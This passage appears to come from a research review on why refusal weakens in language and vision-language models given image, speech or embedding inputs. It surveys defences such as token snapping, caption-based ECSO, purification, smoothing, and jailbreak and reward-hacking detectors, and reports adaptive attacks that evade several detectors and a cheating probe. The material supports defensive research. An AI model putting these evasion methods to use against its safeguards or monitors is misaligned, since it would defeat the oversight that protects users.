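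Safety and usefulness can therefore conflict. The contributions from the rescaling, the additions and the end of the network vanish only under special conditions, so the attention steps and small networks usually have to cancel them. Canceling them exactly for every input in a harmful region determines what these parts compute there and, because the functions are analytic, what they compute for harmless inputs in the larger region. If good answers to harmless requests need anything different, no single set of weights can both give those answers and cancel the contributions exactly in the harmful region.

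Chen and colleagues don't prove that real models meet this last condition, and they note that a defence may only need to make the escape directions small rather than remove them entirely. This difference matters because the theorem doesn't rule out a model that is very nearly ideal on both kinds of request. A steep S-shaped curve, for example, is analytic but can be extremely close to 0 over one range and extremely close to 1 over another.

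The definition doesn't require unusual vectors, since *R* can be large at an input made entirely of tokens. But only someone who controls the vectors, and not just the text, can take tiny steps along it. The explanation therefore predicts that, wherever the input starts, a small step along *R* will weaken refusal and a step of the same length at a right angle to it will have little effect. It fits the attack that left every vector in its own token's Voronoi cell. It also predicts that steps in the opposite direction will make a model safer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* provides some support for this, because it reduces the harmfulness of a model's output by adjusting the prompt's embeddings with feedback from a text-moderation system.

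The experiments by Chen and colleagues are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues tested five text attacks on five open models, and paired each refused request with an attacked version that the model answered. They aligned the two versions, filled the gaps with zero vectors and followed a straight line from one to the other. They used the gradient at the original request as a stand-in for *U*, which makes *R* zero there by construction. A large *R* appeared once they added the zero vectors. They conclude that extra positions expose escape directions, but their *U* has no component at those positions, so any sensitivity there automatically counts toward *R*.

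The same choice affects their finding that *R* accounts for most of the movement towards answering. When an attack adds tokens without changing the request, the line runs entirely through the added positions, so *R* accounts for all the movement by definition. The finding is more informative for attacks that reword the request.

Many attacks also succeeded within the first 5% of the line, but changes that short do not necessarily have small effects. These models rescale each vector before the first attention step, so 5% of a token's embedding can affect that step almost as much as the whole embedding. Later layers may still treat the two differently. Measuring *U* separately and including failed attacks for comparison would test the theory better.

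### More freedom to search

Attacks with continuous inputs may succeed simply because these inputs are easier to search. If every trained model has some inputs on which refusal fails, and continuous inputs make them easier to find by giving an attacker more numbers to adjust and more reliable gradients to follow, then attacks through images, sound and embeddings should succeed more often than attacks through text, even if refusal is no weaker on those inputs.

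Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives an attacker about 15 bits of control over the input. A continuous vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, gives 65,536 bits, as many as about 4,400 tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found that changing the internal vector at a single token position could dictate up to roughly 100 of the tokens that followed, and that each bit of input control gave a similar amount of control over the output whether the attack changed tokens or internal vectors. If that holds for refusal, the advantage of continuous inputs comes from having more bits to adjust. But these experiments tested whether an attack could force an exact text, which is a different task from getting past a refusal.

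If refusal fails only because the attacker has more freedom to search, attacks near the token embeddings should work as well as attacks far from them, given the same number of adjustable values, equally useful gradients and the same amount of computation. The successful attack on Chameleon fits this view, since every vector it used came from the embedding table. But blank pictures lower refusal in some models without any search, which this view can't explain. Random noise is a borderline case, because trying it repeatedly is a simple form of search.

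Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues first thought such pictures were extremely rare exceptions, while Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear behavior of networks. Many researchers later assumed that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, here the set of pictures that could plausibly occur, although Gilmer and colleagues had found some on the manifold in a toy problem. Stutz and colleagues tested this assumption partly on computer-generated letters, for which they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left it almost at a right angle. When they searched only on the manifold, they still found adversarial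 examples, though with more difficulty, and training on these improved the classifier's accuracy on new pictures. This is only an analogy for language models, because a manifold of whole pictures is quite different from a set of token embeddings.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a gap in refusal training might create directions in input space along which refusal weakens quickly, and a search that can adjust many numbers might then find those directions. An experiment to separate the explanations would have to vary one factor at a time in a single model.

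Researchers could test how distance from the token embeddings affects refusal by training several adapters that turn the same written requests into soft tokens, each at a different distance. They would freeze the language model so that training the adapters couldn't change its weights. They would first check that the model follows matching harmless requests equally well through every adapter. Then, without any attack, they would measure how often it refuses harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, to see whether distance changes the refusal threshold or the model's ability to tell the two apart.

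Further versions of the model could get more practice at reading one kind of soft token, or more refusal examples in that form. Finally, an attacker with a fixed amount of computation would search for changes at each distance, with the number of adjustable values varied separately. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Greater distance, equally readable | More reading practice, same refusal examples | More adjustable numbers, same distance |
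|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | fewer refusals, if distance makes inputs less like the refusal examples | little change once the model can read the input | little change |
| Mismatch | fewer refusals, for the same reason | more harmful answers | little change |
| Local directions | no change unless *R* grows | no change unless *R* grows | more successful attacks if the new numbers give access to more of *R* |
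| Search freedom | no change | no change | more successful attacks |

The local-direction and search-freedom explanations predict similar attack results. To distinguish them, researchers could measure *R* for each request before the attack, using an independently estimated *U*. If local directions matter, the same search should get past refusal sooner on requests with a larger *R*. Reducing *R* without limiting the attacker's choices should also make attacks fail more often.

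The hardest part would be changing an input's distance from the token manifold without changing anything else. Li, Sovrano and colleagues controlled what the model could read and which refusals it had seen, but all their inputs were tokens. Adapters that work equally well on harmless requests might still preserve different details of harmful ones, so researchers would also need to test separately from refusal whether the model still recognizes what each harmful request asks for.

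## Checking, snapping or re-describing inputs before the model reads them

Several defences try to keep unusual inputs away from a model without changing its weights, and an operator can use them without knowing why refusal fails on those inputs. Some replace the input vectors with token embeddings or the picture with a caption. Others clean the picture, average over noisy copies of the input, or flag inputs that look like attacks.

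### Snapping each vector to a token

Snapping replaces every input vector with the nearest token embedding. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) defines "nearest" by straight-line distance. In the four-token example, (0.8, 0.1) and (3, 0.1) would both become (1, 0). The model then always receives a string of tokens, which an ordinary text filter can also read.

*Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that makes small changes to the vectors of a request. The paper suggests snapping as a remedy but doesn't test it. In the attack by Li, Fung and colleagues, rounding the altered vectors to tokens recovered the original request. Snapping would therefore leave the model with a plain harmful request, which Llama 2 rarely answers but Vicuna answers fairly often. Snapping should also undo random noise, which probably leaves each vector closest to its own token.

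Vectors that an attacker adds to the request have no original token to return to, but snapping usually makes them ineffective too. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that after snapping, the attack's loss typically returned to its value before optimization. Moving the vectors to the nearest token changed them too much for the attack to keep working.

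An attacker who expects snapping can search among real tokens instead. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tried both approaches on a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that an AI agent has cheated on its task. Freely optimized vectors lost their effect when snapped, but a search over tokens could move the probe's score almost anywhere. In one case, swapping a single token raised the score from 0.003 to 0.877. The search in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* snaps each candidate before scoring it, so snapping it again changes nothing. Snapping therefore limits attackers to real tokens. This still helps, since attacks on Gemma-2-9B succeeded much less often under that limit.

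Snapping isn't practical for pictures or sound. If a vector has a cosine of *c* with its nearest token, only *c*² of its squared length lies along that token's direction, and snapping discards the rest. The speech vectors that Kielian and colleagues measured typically had cosines of 0.11 to 0.14, so snapping would keep only 1–2% of their squared length. The choice of token can still carry some meaning, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B the nearest token seldom names the object in the picture, so a snapped photograph would mostly be a list of unrelated words.

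Chameleon's tokenizer does something similar without losing the picture, because its vocabulary includes tokens for pictures, but optimized pictures still got through it.

Snapping also affects people who send vectors for ordinary reasons. It leaves stored embeddings of text unchanged but alters soft tokens trained for a task. Most of the soft tokens trained for mathematics and programming, for example, would revert to the tokens they started from, which would erase the training. If a server can recover the text by looking up the nearest tokens, customers who send token embeddings for privacy are hiding very little from it.

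### Replacing the picture with a caption

A caption keeps more of a picture than snapping does, and it also consists entirely of tokens. The best-known captioning method is ECSO, introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It is based on two observations about early vision-language models. Most of these models usually gave safe answers to the harmful requests in VLSafe only when the pictures were left out. They were also good at classifying their own answers as safe or unsafe. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so correctly for more than 95% of 1,000 of its answers, with or without the picture.

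ECSO first has the model answer normally, then prompts it to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. If the model classifies it as harmless, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the image that is relevant to the user's question, then answers again using the caption in place of the image, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful part of the request is usually in the picture. When the same requests came as text, 81.9% of the model's answers were harmless.

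| Picture | Harmless answers, no defence | Harmless answers, ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Harmful words | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Scene with harmful words | 48.8% | 86.4% |

(The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1% for the last two starting points, but the results for its eight categories average 48.1% and 48.8%, which also match the gains it reports.)

On VLSafe, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. Gou and colleagues conclude that removing the picture restores the model's safety, but their own control suggests that it contributes fairly little. When they left the picture in the input next to the caption, the share was still 85.6%, so about 65 of the 71 points came from the rest of the procedure, such as the caption and the instruction to be ethical. If the position of the image vectors were the main problem, leaving them in should have undone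 most of the gain. The picture made a larger difference on MM-SafetyBench, where it carries the harmful content.

ECSO hardly changed scores on ordinary picture tasks, mainly because it rarely intervened. The five models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of their answers on any of three tests. ShareGPT4V, for example, flagged 4.24% of its answers on MMBench, and its score fell from 66.5 to 66.1. If the whole drop came from the flagged questions, accuracy on those fell by about 9 points. With a general caption that wasn't based on the question, the score was 65.8, which implies a drop of about 17 points on the flagged questions. In one example, the general caption left out where two elephants were standing, and the model got a question about them wrong.

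Lost detail can also affect safety, because a caption may omit the small text or logical structure that makes a picture harmful (*SafeCap*, 2026). *SafeCap* trains a model to write better captions before answering. It rewards a caption when a separate text-only model, given that caption, reaches the same safety outcome as the model's own answer. This method requires changing the model's weights.

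ECSO is also much less useful when the attack is in the text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested it on harmful requests disguised as programming or logic problems. It did almost nothing with text alone, but attaching an unrelated picture made it far more effective. Their main hypothesis is that ECSO's second check runs only when there is a picture. All results in the table are with ECSO on. The harmful requests are disguised as code, except for Claude, where they are disguised as logic problems because the provider's filter blocked most of the code.

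| Model | Harmful answers, text → with picture | Harmless requests refused, text → with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% → 32% | 21% → 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% → 10% | 11% → 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% → 4% | 4% → 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% → 41% | 3% → 63% |

The trade-off is good only for GPT-4o mini. Most of the extra refusals come from the picture rather than ECSO, since they also appeared with ECSO switched off. A blank picture similarly makes some open models stricter. The added strictness barely reduced harmful answers to the disguised requests, perhaps because the models didn't detect that the requests were harmful.

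One way to avoid the extra refusals is to attach the picture only when a second model classifies the request as disguised. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this brought refusals of harmless requests back down to 11% and kept the full protection against requests disguised as code. But the second model detected only 12–16% of requests disguised as logic problems, and 42% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 13% when every request got a picture.

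The study includes a small test of an attacker who knows the defence, with 50 requests to GPT-4o mini. The code attacks succeeded 78% of the time without a defence and 6% of the time with ECSO and the unrelated picture. A picture designed to influence the caption raised this to 24%, though many of those successes were unfinished code that the judge probably shouldn't have counted. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did not try putting the disguised request itself in the picture, which is an obvious next step for an attacker.

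### Cleaning the picture

Optimized pictures often depend on slight changes to many pixels, and a defender can try to remove these while keeping what the picture shows. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise to the picture in small steps. After each step, it compares the image encoder's output with the output from the step before. It stops adding noise once the two are similar enough, on the assumption that the noise has drowned out the attack. A diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) then restores a clean picture. Earlier methods used the same amount of noise for every picture.

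Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores the correct label under certain conditions. Suppose that when someone adds noise to the clean picture, a classifier still gives the right label with a probability of at least *p*, and any other label with a probability of at most *q*. If the attack changed the picture by a vector *δ*, the most likely label for the attacked picture is also the right one once the noise in each color value, relative to the picture, has a typical size of at least

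*s* = 2‖*δ*‖ / (*z*(*p*) − *z*(*q*))

where *z* is the same function as in the threshold formula. With *p* = 0.84 and *q* = 0.16, the denominator is about 2, so *s* is about ‖*δ*‖.

The guarantee is weak for pictures of realistic size. If an attacker changes each of the 338,688 color values in a LLaVA-1.5 picture by 3% of its range, ‖*δ*‖ is 0.03 × √338,688, or about 17. The noise would then have to be about 17 times the full range of a color value. That would leave nothing recognizable, so the classifier couldn't meet the condition on *p*. But the theorem covers the worst possible change of a given length, and real attacks are probably much more fragile.

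Across six datasets and three models, DiffCAP restored captions and answers to questions better than earlier defences, and restored labels about as well. However, none of these tasks measures refusal. Fu and colleagues note that attackers who knew about earlier purification methods could often defeat them, and attribute this mainly to the weaker image generators of the time.

A cleaned picture still enters the language model as soft tokens, and there is no reason to expect these to be much closer to the token embeddings than the original picture's were. If cleaning restores refusal, it does so by removing a specific pattern. Cleaning should do little against pictures with a readable harmful meaning, because it is meant to preserve meaning. The transferable picture with letter-like shapes might still work after cleaning for the same reason.

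### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing applies a similar idea to the vectors. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, which makes ten copies of a request's embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and has the model predict the next token for every copy. The most common prediction becomes the next token of the answer. RESTA chooses the first 20 tokens this way, then lets the model continue from the original embeddings. This assumes that an answer that begins as a refusal will remain one.

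The vote makes a moderate tendency to refuse more reliable. If each of ten noisy copies has an independent 70% chance of starting with the same word of refusal, at least six will do so about 85% of the time.

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on published attack prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, and IFEval measures how often the model follows precise instructions.

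| Model and attack | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, optimized string of tokens | 94% → 9% | 61.5 → 57.7 | 47.0 → 31.4 |
| The same, with more noise | 94% → 2% | 61.5 → 50.3 | 47.0 → 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, request reworded by a model | 84.1% → 50.0% | 61.5 → 60.5 | 47.0 → 44.4 |
| The same, with more noise | 84.1% → 30.4% | 61.5 → 50.3 | 47.0 → 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, template and random search | 96% → 44% | 61.5 → 59.2 | 47.0 → 34.8 |
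| Llama-2-7B, template and random search | 69% → 0% | 51.0 → 48.9 | 38.3 → 36.8 |

RESTA works best on optimized strings, which rely on exact tokens, and less well on rewordings, whose meaning survives the noise. A simple perplexity filter did even better on the optimized strings, catching all of them while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless prompts, but it did little against the other attacks. On Vicuna, the RESTA setting that cut the success rate of optimized strings to 9% also lowered the model's instruction-following score by a third.

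Noise can protect a model in RESTA even though Dubey and colleagues used it to get past refusals. Their attacker needed only one unsafe answer among many noisy tries, while RESTA follows the majority, so one unlucky copy has little influence. Their requests also started out plain, so there was no carefully tuned attack for the noise to disrupt. RESTA's noise could still weaken refusal of plain harmful requests, which the RESTA tests don't cover. Those tests also involve only text models and attacks optimized without RESTA in place.

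### Novelty and harm

Other defences leave the input unchanged and decide whether to let it through, some by looking for harmful content. *GuardAlign* compares patches of a picture with descriptions of unsafe things, and also makes the model pay more attention to a safety instruction. The two steps together reduced unsafe answers by up to 39% on a set of harmful picture requests, and the model's score on ordinary questions about pictures rose from 78.51% to 79.21%.

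Detectors of unusual inputs learn what harmless inputs look like and flag everything else, so they need no list of harmful content. This approach is attractive if attacks work by being unlike familiar inputs. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) show its weakness in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. JailDAM, a detector trained only on harmless examples, had a precision of 95% in its original test, meaning that 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When the test included unfamiliar kinds of harmless input, such as questions about medical scans, precision fell to 57%. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of attacks, down from 97.6%, but it often mistook unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks.

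Hua and colleagues therefore compare each input with examples of both kinds. They take the model's internal state at the last input position in a middle layer, pass it through a small network that separates harmful from harmless examples, and compute

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest harmful group

One version measures each distance relative to how spread out the group is. Suppose a medical question and an attack are both 8 units from the nearest harmless group. A detector fitted only to harmless examples treats them the same. If the medical question is 10 units from the nearest harmful group and the attack is 3, subtracting those distances from 8 gives scores of −2 and 5, and only the attack looks suspicious.

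In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this version caught 97.2% of attacks, including a type held out of its training, but it also flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs. A second version, based on nearest neighbors, caught 94.1% and flagged 10.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average false-alarm rates were between 18% and 25%. Half of the test inputs were attacks, so these rates look more tolerable than they would be in practice. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 15.2% means about 156 false alarms for every attack caught. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The method also failed on attacks spread over several conversation turns until the researchers added five to ten examples of them to its training.

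### Following an input through the layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe MTK, a detector that stores the internal states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer of the model. For a new input, MTK sorts the stored prompts by distance at each layer and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the two closest prompts are harmful and the third is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3. Harmless inputs tend to have low average ranks at every layer, while attacks often move between harmful and harmless neighbors. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on the ranks of harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences.

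On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of attacks that used optimized strings, and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary requests and 2% of harmless requests that sound risky. The researchers also compared detectors on attacks with pictures. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input (0.5 is guessing). Each cell gives the result for LLaVA-1.6-7B first and Qwen-VL-Chat second. HiddenDetect (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the internal states point towards words such as "sorry".

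| Detector | AUROC | False alarms on risky-sounding harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 / 0.924 | 1.4% / 7.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.928 / 0.878 | 23.4% / 11.5% |
| ECSO's self-check | 0.825 / 0.683 | 14.7% / 24.7% |
| JailDAM | 0.627 / 0.593 | 27.1% / 21.4% |

MTK's false-alarm rates are low partly because its stored harmless prompts included 50 risky-sounding examples from the same benchmark used to test it. In a similar comparison on text, giving other detectors such examples reduced their false alarms but usually made them miss more attacks.

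MTK is consistent with the finding about novelty. Its anomaly detector is trained only on harmless inputs, but the ranks already depend on where the harmful prompts are, so MTK, too, compares each input with both harmless and harmful ones.

### Attackers who know the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. The attacker searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer and keeps the detector's score low. The other three detectors in the table, like HiddenDetect, rely on the model's internal states or gradients. The "undetected success" columns give the share of attacks that got an answer and escaped detection.

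| Detector | Caught, Llama-2-7B | Undetected success, Llama-2-7B | Caught, Vicuna-7B | Undetected success, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

The four older detectors are nearly useless against this attacker. HiddenDetect's failure shows that an input can lead to a harmful answer while producing almost none of the refusal signal that the detector relies on.

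MTK's advantage may be smaller than it appears. Its ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient. The researchers instead attacked it using smooth substitutes for the ranks, such as the distance to the stored harmless prompts. A better substitute might work, as it did for Chameleon's tokenizer. Hua and colleagues' main experiments don't include an attacker who adapts to their detector.

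### When the attacker runs the model

None of these defences works if the attacker runs the model, because they are extra steps around the weights that someone with their own copy can leave out. Schwinn and colleagues assumed this situation for the standard embedding-space attack, and in their 2023 paper they questioned whether open models can be protected from it at all.

*Embedding Poisoning* describes an attack in which the attacker uploads altered model files for other people to run. The altered code changes the vectors after the look-up, so snapping would help only if it ran after that code. Comparing the files' hashes (short fingerprints of their contents) with trusted values would reveal the tampering before anyone runs the model.

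Snapping provides the firmest guarantee on a server that accepts vectors from its users, because the model then receives only tokens. Captioning and cleaning work only on pictures, so they can't help with vectors that a user supplies directly. Smoothing and detectors can handle any vectors, but the tests of MTK limited the informed attacker to tokens. An attacker who can choose the vectors freely and has a copy of the same open model to practice on would probably escape detection more often. An operator who needs pictures can accept only image files and run the encoder on the server, which at least limits users to soft tokens that some picture can produce.

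## Projectors built to keep images near token embeddings

A developer can train or design the projector to keep its output close to the token embeddings, which narrows the range of soft tokens that images can produce. If image vectors weaken refusal because they lie far from the token embeddings, such a projector should restore refusal.

### The modality gap and unsafe answers

Yang and colleagues first looked for a link between the modality gap and safety in existing models. They measured each model's gap with the Modality Integration Rate, and its unsafe rate on 750 harmful requests from the HADES jailbreak benchmark, each paired with a matching photograph from the web. Models with a larger gap after fine-tuning gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The gap after the first stage of training, which trains only the projector, had a correlation of 0.78 with unsafe answers.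 The gaps at the two stages had a correlation of 0.93, so the researchers conclude that the gap arises in the first stage and persists.

These correlations rest on very few models. The paper refers to five but names four: two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. An appendix table lists gaps for a slightly different five. Four of those are LLaVA versions, made up of two pairs that each share a first stage, so the table has only three distinct values for that stage. Even with five unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.71 about 18% of the time and 0.78 about 12% of the time. The models also differ in size, captions and fine-tuning method, any of which could affect both the gap and safety.

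### Adding the gap to the training loss

Changing the gap within one model gives better evidence. The method that Yang and colleagues propose, REGAP, adds a term to the loss in the first stage of training. If a picture becomes the soft tokens *v*₁ to *v*ₘ and the tokens of its caption have the embeddings *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the term is the average squared distance over all pairs:

*L*_gap = (1/*mn*) Σₐ Σ_b ‖*v*ₐ − *t*_b‖²

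*L*_total = *L*_caption + α *L*_gap

Here *L*_caption is the usual loss for predicting the caption. The added term is much larger at first, so the researchers choose α to make the two terms equal during a warm-up period and then keep α fixed. They don't use the Modality Integration Rate itself because it requires the square root of large matrices, which is slow and numerically unstable. The second stage of training is unchanged.

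The paper describes this term as matching images and text in fine detail, but the formula compares every soft token with every token in the caption equally, so it doesn't pull the vector for a patch of dog towards "dog" in particular. For a single soft token *v*, the average equals ‖*v* − *t̄*‖² plus a constant, where *t̄* is the mean of the caption's embeddings, so the term pulls every soft token towards that mean. If the caption consists of the four tokens in the plane from the earlier example, a soft token at (1, 0), exactly on one of them, has an average squared distance of 2. A soft token at (0, 0), one unit from all four, has an average of 1, so minimising the term favours (0, 0). The caption loss counteracts this pull, because the model would get no information from a picture whose vectors were all at one point.

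Much of the distance that the term removes may come from the length of the image vectors. In the unmodified LLaVA, the distances between image and text vectors were more than 30 times the distances between text vectors. Two token embeddings at a right angle are 1.41 token lengths apart, so the image vectors must be roughly 40 token lengths long. REGAP could remove most of that distance by shortening the image vectors, even if they still pointed in different directions from every token embedding. The paper doesn't report vector lengths or nearest-token cosines, which would show whether this happened.

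### How much safety REGAP restores

The main test used a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a classifier trained on human feedback judged the responses. The "text only" column gives the unsafe rate of Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, without any picture. The last column gives the share of the difference in unsafe rate between Vicuna and LLaVA that REGAP removes.

| Test and type of picture | Text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with REGAP | Share recovered |
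|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 39% |
| HADES, optimized pictures | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 34% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% | 12% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful words | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% | 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated scene | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, scene with words | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| FigStep, request written in the picture | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% | under 1% |
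| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 15% |

On average, REGAP recovers 5.6 of the 38 points of lost safety, or about 15%. This probably understates its effect, because in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep the harmful content is in the picture and the accompanying text is harmless, so Vicuna had little to refuse without the picture. In the ECSO tests, LLaVA gave harmful answers to much more than 2.6% of the written-out requests. In the three HADES tests, where the text itself is harmful, REGAP recovers about 28%. Some of the remaining loss may come from the second stage of training, which changed the language model's weights.

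Even 28% is low if the gap is the main cause. REGAP lowered LLaVA's post-fine-tuning Modality Integration Rate from 3.81 to 1.85, well below the 2.53 of an unmodified ShareGPT4V. Yet ShareGPT4V was still the safer model, the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the gap determined safety. Its average unsafe rate was 39.5%, compared with 44.8% for the REGAP model. On the web photographs, which the correlations were based on, the rates were 47.2% and 52.0%.

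Among ordinary models, a smaller gap goes with fewer unsafe answers, even though all their image vectors are far from the tokens. This would be hard to explain if refusal returned only very close to actual tokens, which weakens the objection that REGAP doesn't bring vectors close enough. The near-zero change on FigStep also counts against position as the main cause there, since its pictures pass through the same retrained projector as the photographs.

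Yang and colleagues also tried applying the term further inside LLaVA. On web photographs, the unsafe rate was 52.0% with the term at the input, 63.2% with it at the first three layers, and 63.5% with it at the last layer. On generated pictures, the two deeper versions did slightly worse than no defence. These results favor the input as the place to intervene, but all three versions train the same projector, and the paper doesn't show that they reduced the gap by similar amounts. Applying the term during fine-tuning instead barely helped, and sometimes left the model unable to produce useful output.

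### Other models, and costs

The gains were larger in the other two models. ShareGPT4V's average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and on FigStep, where LLaVA had hardly changed, it fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. MiniGPT-4's average on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers had only part of the training data and their version couldn't follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks, and a model that understands less also gives fewer harmful answers. The researchers read all the responses to check that they were reasonable, but they report performance on ordinary tasks only for LLaVA.

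There, REGAP lowered the average score over ten benchmarks only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5 according to the paper, though the ten scores it lists average 47.1 and 46.5. The largest loss was 2.6 points on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, and the largest gain was also 2.6 points, on a general test called MMStar. None of these benchmarks contains harmless requests that sound risky, so REGAP may have made the model more likely to refuse in general, as a blank picture does in some models, without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

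REGAP works better together with a robust image encoder, one trained to produce similar output for a clean picture and an attacked copy. The table gives average unsafe rates for LLaVA over the same seven tests:

| Other defence | Alone | With REGAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 44.8% |
| SimCLIP, a robust encoder | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| RobustCLIP, a robust encoder | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| CMRM, which corrects internal states | 45.2% | 40.5% |

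With SimCLIP, the combined reduction is 16.9 points, more than the 11.8 points from adding the two separate reductions. The paper doesn't explain why. It describes the combinations as reaching the safety of text-only models on every benchmark, but 33.5% is still far above 12.4%. Only the optimized pictures come close, at 29.1% compared with 26.1%.

That result may also overstate the defence's effectiveness. Yang and colleagues adapted these pictures from an earlier attack and don't describe optimizing new ones against the retrained models. A picture optimized for one model usually fails on another, so changing the projector could lower the success rate without making the model harder to attack with pictures optimized for it.

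### Matching only the length

A simpler kind of projector controls the length of the image vectors but not their direction. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) compared image and text vectors in several models and found that some projectors, such as those in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, shorten the encoder's output considerably. Image and text vectors still differed substantially in length in every model. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the token embeddings had grown longer, which the paper interprets as the language model adjusting to the long image vectors.

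The most direct way to match lengths is to rescale the projector's raw output *v*:

*x* = *g* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The number *g* starts at the average length of the model's token embeddings. Kielian and colleagues used this in one version of their speech adapter. Their standard version ends in a layer norm, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. They note that earlier work on images started a layer norm at the average token length in the same way. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, also puts a layer norm after the projector to keep image vectors from dominating the first attention layer or vanishing in it.

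Vectors that start at the same length as token embeddings may not stay that length if training can change it, as the long speech vectors in Qwen2.5 show. Matching the length also isn't enough to place an input among the token embeddings. The speech vectors in the Gemma models kept the right length but still pointed away from every token embedding.

A length-matched projector would make a good control for REGAP, since it would remove the same excess length without pulling the vectors towards any token. If it lowered the unsafe rate as much as REGAP does, the direction of the vectors would have contributed little to REGAP's effect. Nobody seems to have published a test of refusal with such a projector. It would have to be trained with matched lengths from the start, because Fan and colleagues found that shrinking the image vectors of an already trained LLaVA harmed its understanding of pictures.

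### Soft tokens as weighted averages

Other designs guarantee a position relative to the vocabulary. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, replace the usual projector with one that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight and outputs the weighted average of their embeddings. For a feature vector *f* from the image encoder,

*p* = softmax(LayerNorm(*W*₂ LayerNorm(*W*₁ *f*)))

*x* = Σₖ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ

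where *e*ₖ is the embedding of token *k*, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices that the model learns. The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so *x* always lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, this connector scored an average of 58.8 on nine tests of reading documents, tables and charts, compared with 53.1 for an ordinary projector trained on the same data.

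*LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) builds soft tokens from 19,200 common tokens that the Llama and Qwen vocabularies share. The connector outputs weights for these tokens rather than vectors, so a developer can train it with one language model and reuse it with another that has embeddings for the same tokens. With a connector trained on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, Qwen2.5-14B reached between 95% and just over 100% of its usual scores on seven image benchmarks after the normal second stage of training.

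The paper calls the weights a probability distribution, but its printed formula, *p* = *W* · MLP(*f*), contains no softmax. Without one, the weights can be negative or arbitrarily large. Since 19,200 embeddings will normally span the whole input space, such weights could produce any vector, and the connector would not constrain where its outputs lie.

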